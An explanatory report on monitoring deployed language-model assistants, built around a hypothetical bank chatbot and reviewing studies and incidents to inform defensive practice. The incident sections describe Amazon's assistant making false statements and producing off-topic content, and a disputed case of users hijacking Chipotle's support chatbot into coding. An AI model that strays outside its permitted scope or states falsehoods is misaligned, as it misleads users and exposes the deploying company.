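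| Privacy and data governance | 10 | 6 |
| No accepted standards | 9 | 2 |
| Fairness and ethics rarely monitored | 4 | 17 |

Naveed and colleagues think the last row may reflect how narrowly people monitor, since a team that never compares groups has no difficulties to report. The row therefore may not mean that developers have largely solved fairness. The 17 sources also include content-safety checks and monitors of a model's reasoning, so probably fewer than 17 would help a bank find out whether its assistant treats Turkish-speaking customers worse.

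Product websites may distort the first column too, because vendors tend to describe problems that their products solve. The eight interview studies in the review mention 44 problems in total, while 39 product websites mention only 63.

### Concerns raised at NIST's workshops

In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues held three workshops on monitoring AI systems and then compared the discussions with 87 papers. They thank about 200 outside experts, plus staff from more than ten federal agencies. The workshop attendance figures add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of over 250.

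They sorted the contributions into six categories of monitoring. The questions in the table apply each category to the bank.

| Category | A question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still answer card questions correctly after a model update? |
| Operations | Do replies still arrive within a few seconds? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the answers and know how far to trust them? |
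| Security | Is anyone hijacking the assistant's instructions or misusing it? |
| Compliance | Does the assistant keep to banking rules and the model supplier's terms? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do customers manage their money better or worse because of it? |

A tool that reads prompts and replies can help answer most of these questions, but not the last one. To answer that one, the bank would have to look at customers' savings and debts over several years, and even then it would struggle to separate the assistant's effect from other influences.

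Participants described several barriers that apply directly to prompts, including a lack of reliable reference answers to check replies against and logs scattered across systems. The bank's app, its guardrail and its model supplier may each hold part of Anna Brandt's exchange, and a reviewer has to put the parts together before deciding what went wrong.

Intent is even harder to judge, because a scammer and a parent whose daughter is studying in Spain could both ask, "How long does a transfer abroad take?" Participants also wanted to know who uses a system, because an answer that is fine for a doctor may be risky for a child. But a company that collects this information has more personal data to protect.

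User feedback is a poor substitute for monitoring. One participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 5% of the bank's customers are dissatisfied with a reply, and 20% of those customers answer the survey, compared with 2% of everyone else. About a third of the responses would then be negative, so the bank would greatly overestimate how often the assistant fails.

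Participants also said that many organisations don't check for violations of their own terms of service. One gave the example of people adapting a model to produce child sexual abuse material. That example comes from a single participant, and Rao and colleagues give no figure for how many organisations fail to check.

The same caution applies to the rest of the report, because the organisers took notes instead of recording the workshops and didn't ask participants to rank the problems. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some choosing more than one role. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, but the difference could also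 reflect who attended.

### Developers who can't read their users' messages

Privacy rules can stop a company's own developers from seeing how people use their product. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied this at Microsoft in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*. They interviewed 26 people from product teams that had built features on language models, then surveyed a larger group, of whom 182 answered the questions about language models.

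In conventional software, a developer who can't see a user's data can still learn a lot from a crash report. A language model can give a bad answer without crashing, so the developer may have no information about the failure. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons helped little, because few users clicked them. Some teams therefore counted how often the model apologised, and others compared the model's text with what the user finally kept.

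A few teams had a language model read the conversations for them. On one team, an LLM judge scored each conversation as it happened, and the system saved only the score. The developers saw a daily quality chart but no messages. The bank could do the same with scope violations, storing a 1 for Brandt's exchange and discarding her words.

The drawback is that a chart doesn't show why a number changed. If the share of good conversations fell from 95% to 90% overnight, the developers wouldn't know whether the assistant had got worse, users had started asking harder questions, or the judge had changed.

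One team checked its judge without reading users' private text. It showed users the judge's rating and asked whether they agreed. The developers received only the two ratings and treated a large gap between them as a sign that something was wrong. This works for qualities that users can assess, such as whether a summary is useful. It wouldn't work for tax advice, because Brandt might give full marks to a confident answer that was wrong and that the bank had forbidden.

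The survey shows how many respondents had tried such methods.

| Practice | Had tried it | Tried it and didn't find it useful |
|---|---|---|
| New usage measures, such as apology rates | 58.1% | 0.7% |
| LLM judges for subjective qualities | 50.6% | 3.3% |
| Extensive guardrails | 44.2% | 2.9% |
| Automatic alerts | 36.4% | 2.2% |
| LLM judges that read live conversations in place of developers | 24.8% | 0.7% |

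Nahar and colleagues call the first column "adopted", but it includes people who tried a method and didn't like it. The 0.7% in the second column is probably one person. That column looks like strong support, but about two thirds of respondents also reported that evaluations by language models were unreliable and often had to be repeated. Developers can find a language model judge useful because it saves them work, even if it is often wrong.

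The interviews show another limit of self-reports. One participant described three levels of guardrail: the model's training, the instructions in its system prompt, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Only the filter is really a guardrail, but if a survey had asked this person how many the product had, the answer might have been three.

Another participant's team learned from a user's public complaint that its guardrails were blocking too much. The team had no good measure of how sensitive the guardrails were. A bank can avoid this by having reviewers read a sample of blocked messages, if its privacy rules allow it.

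All of these results come from one company with its own rules and tools, and fewer than 3% of survey recipients responded. The judges were also 2024 models, so the complaints about reliability may be out of date. However, Anthropic still used a version of the basic method in its 2026 trial with outside researchers.

### From an alert to a cause

Software now does most of the detection, but people still do most of the investigation and find it hard. Difficulty tracing a fault to the right component is the most commonly reported problem in the review by Naveed and colleagues. It appears in 31 sources, and only a few offer help with it.

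One team in the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held in 2025 spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed data import setting. Members of five of the groups had no overall map of how data moved through their systems, so they worked backwards step by step. Teams in the other two groups had such a map, and one of them quickly found the filter that had caused a drop in its number of samples.

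Often teams already had the information they needed, but in the wrong place. One participant said his team recorded every version of its configuration but did not automatically compare the times of changes with the times of alerts. The bank could easily make this comparison for its assistant by storing the versions of the system prompt, model and guardrail with each trace. If scope violations doubled at 14:00 on Tuesday and someone had edited the system prompt at 13:55, the reviewer would know to check that edit first.

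Another team reduced false alarms by alerting only when two signals changed together, such as an increase in missing values and a shift in predictions. For prompts, the bank might investigate a rise in off-topic flags only if customers also phoned more often after using the assistant. This would miss some problems, because a customer who unknowingly receives wrong tax advice has no reason to phone.

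These focus groups discussed predictive models, so the details may not carry over to language models. *Design Principles and Guidelines for LLM Observability* (2025), a study with 30 participants, addresses language models directly. According to Naveed and colleagues, it argues that developers need to connect what happens in the application with the prompts, replies and steps in between. In Brandt's case, the trace might show a fast reply that passed every check, while the bank's phone records show that she called an hour later to ask the same question. The bank can link the two records only if both contain the same customer or conversation identifier.

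Responsibility for monitoring is often unclear. Teams in four of the focus groups had gaps in their monitoring, often at the boundary between two teams' parts of the system. At a bank, the app developers might be responsible for the traces, the compliance department for defining tax advice, and the supplier for the model. If an alert goes to all three, each may assume that another is dealing with it.

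### Incidents that a text monitor could have caught

Incident reports usually describe real failures in more detail than surveys do, but they can't show how common those failures are. Suppose 1,000 companies run assistants and two make the news for answering off-topic requests. The problem could be limited to those two companies, or it could affect about 100 if journalists hear about only one case in 50. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues pointed out that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and that companies have little incentive to report their own failures. Each public database of AI incidents also uses its own criteria, so readers can't simply add up their totals.

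Amazon's shopping assistant is a fairly well-documented case of scope violation. 404 Media's *Amazon's Hidden Chatbot Recommends Nazi Books and Lies About Amazon Working Conditions* describes the assistant as a tool meant to find information in customer reviews. In reporters' tests, it recommended racist books, made false statements about working conditions at Amazon, and wrote a cover letter with invented experience.

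An off-topic detector should have caught the letter, which has nothing to do with product reviews. The book recommendations are harder to catch, because Amazon sells books and a request for a recommendation is close to the tool's purpose. Amazon would have needed a detector for hateful content that also recognised the titles.

The better-known story about the restaurant chain Chipotle is much less certain. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that a developer went viral for turning Pepper, Chipotle's customer-support chatbot, into a coding assistant. In March, CX Foundation (2026) also treated the story as true, traced it to a LinkedIn post, and said Chipotle had since fixed the problem.

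Chipotle denies the incident. Its spokeswoman told the trade publication CIO.com that the post "was Photoshopped" and that the company's chatbot, Pepper, doesn't use generative AI and can't write code. The article, reposted on longform.social, calls the case unconfirmed. It also describes people getting Amazon's chatbot to write a short program and give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. In June, *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted the developers of an open-source coding tool, who said they had built it on Pepper and that the chatbot was still live. The tool is at least partly a joke, so their claim is weak evidence.

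These accounts can't all be right. If Pepper can't write code, Chipotle had nothing to fix, and if Chipotle fixed the problem in March, the tool shouldn't have worked in June. The incident is therefore a poor basis for estimating risk, though the Amazon cases show that this type of failure does happen.

Chipotle could probably settle the matter by searching its logs for the exchange in the post. A bank accused in the same way might no longer have the text if it deletes messages after 30 days, but if it kept a keyed hash of every reply, it could compare the hash of the published reply with those. A match would show that the assistant had sent the reply, but the lack of a match would not prove that it hadn't, since someone might have cropped the reply before posting it.

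According to South Korean press reports, three employees in Samsung's semiconductor division entered confidential material into ChatGPT within about three weeks in 2023, soon after the division allowed staff to use it. One pasted in faulty source code, another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment, and a third submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung first limited prompts to 1,024 bytes. In May, Bloomberg reported that the company had banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks.

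OpenAI could have detected that the prompts contained code, but it couldn't easily have known that the code was secret, since millions of people paste in code that isn't. Samsung could have recognized its own code more easily by comparing outgoing text with fingerprints of its files, at least for messages sent through its network. The limit on length was a cruder measure that would stop someone from pasting in a long program, but not a password. Brandt's whole message, with her name and account number, is less than 200 bytes.

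A ban also leaves employers unable to see what employees enter through a personal account on their own phone. Participants in the NIST workshops called this a real obstacle. The reports about Samsung describe the cases the company found, and neither they nor the ban show how many it missed.

### Incidents that prompt detectors would have missed

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz could also have taken full control of the database. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly blocked public access.

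Monitoring prompts and replies would not have detected the exposed database, because the model was behaving normally. DeepSeek needed to monitor the database itself. Regular scans from outside its network would have found the open connection, and access records would have shown whether anyone read the logs before Wiz did, which the public still doesn't know.

The case shows that a bank's monitoring logs may be the most valuable thing an attacker can steal. Besides removing account numbers before storage, the bank should keep its traces free of passwords and access keys, which a thief could use to get into other systems.

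The breach at Mixpanel in November 2025 was less serious, although it is easy to mistake for a leak of prompts. OpenAI used software from Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how developers used its API website. An attacker copied data including developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. OpenAI said the data contained no chats, prompts, passwords, access keys or payment details, and stopped using Mixpanel.

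OpenAI couldn't have seen the theft in its own logs, because it happened on Mixpanel's systems. Mixpanel discovered the attack on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. A company can, however, monitor the data it sends out. A bank could list every field that its website passes to an analytics supplier and ask whether the supplier needs each one. For example, the supplier doesn't need people's email addresses to count how many of them click on the assistant.

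Criminals could still use the stolen details. Someone who knows that Brandt is a customer of the bank and uses its assistant can send her a convincing fake email about "your recent question". A monitor on the assistant wouldn't detect that email either, but the bank might notice a sudden rise in customers asking whether a message is genuine.

### A court order to keep the logs

Companies can also lose control of their logs through court orders. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's replies as possible evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days.

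OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already saved under the order and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

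In a separate dispute over what the publishers could see, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give them a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. As with any redacted log, some users may still be identifiable.

A bank can prepare for a lawsuit, though monitoring its assistant can't prevent one. If it promises to delete customers' messages after 30 days, it should add that a court may require it to keep them longer. It also needs a way to preserve the relevant conversations, for example by customer or date, without stopping all deletion. The exemption for customers with no stored data suggests a simpler protection. If a bank checks each message in memory and keeps only a score, it has much less to hand over.
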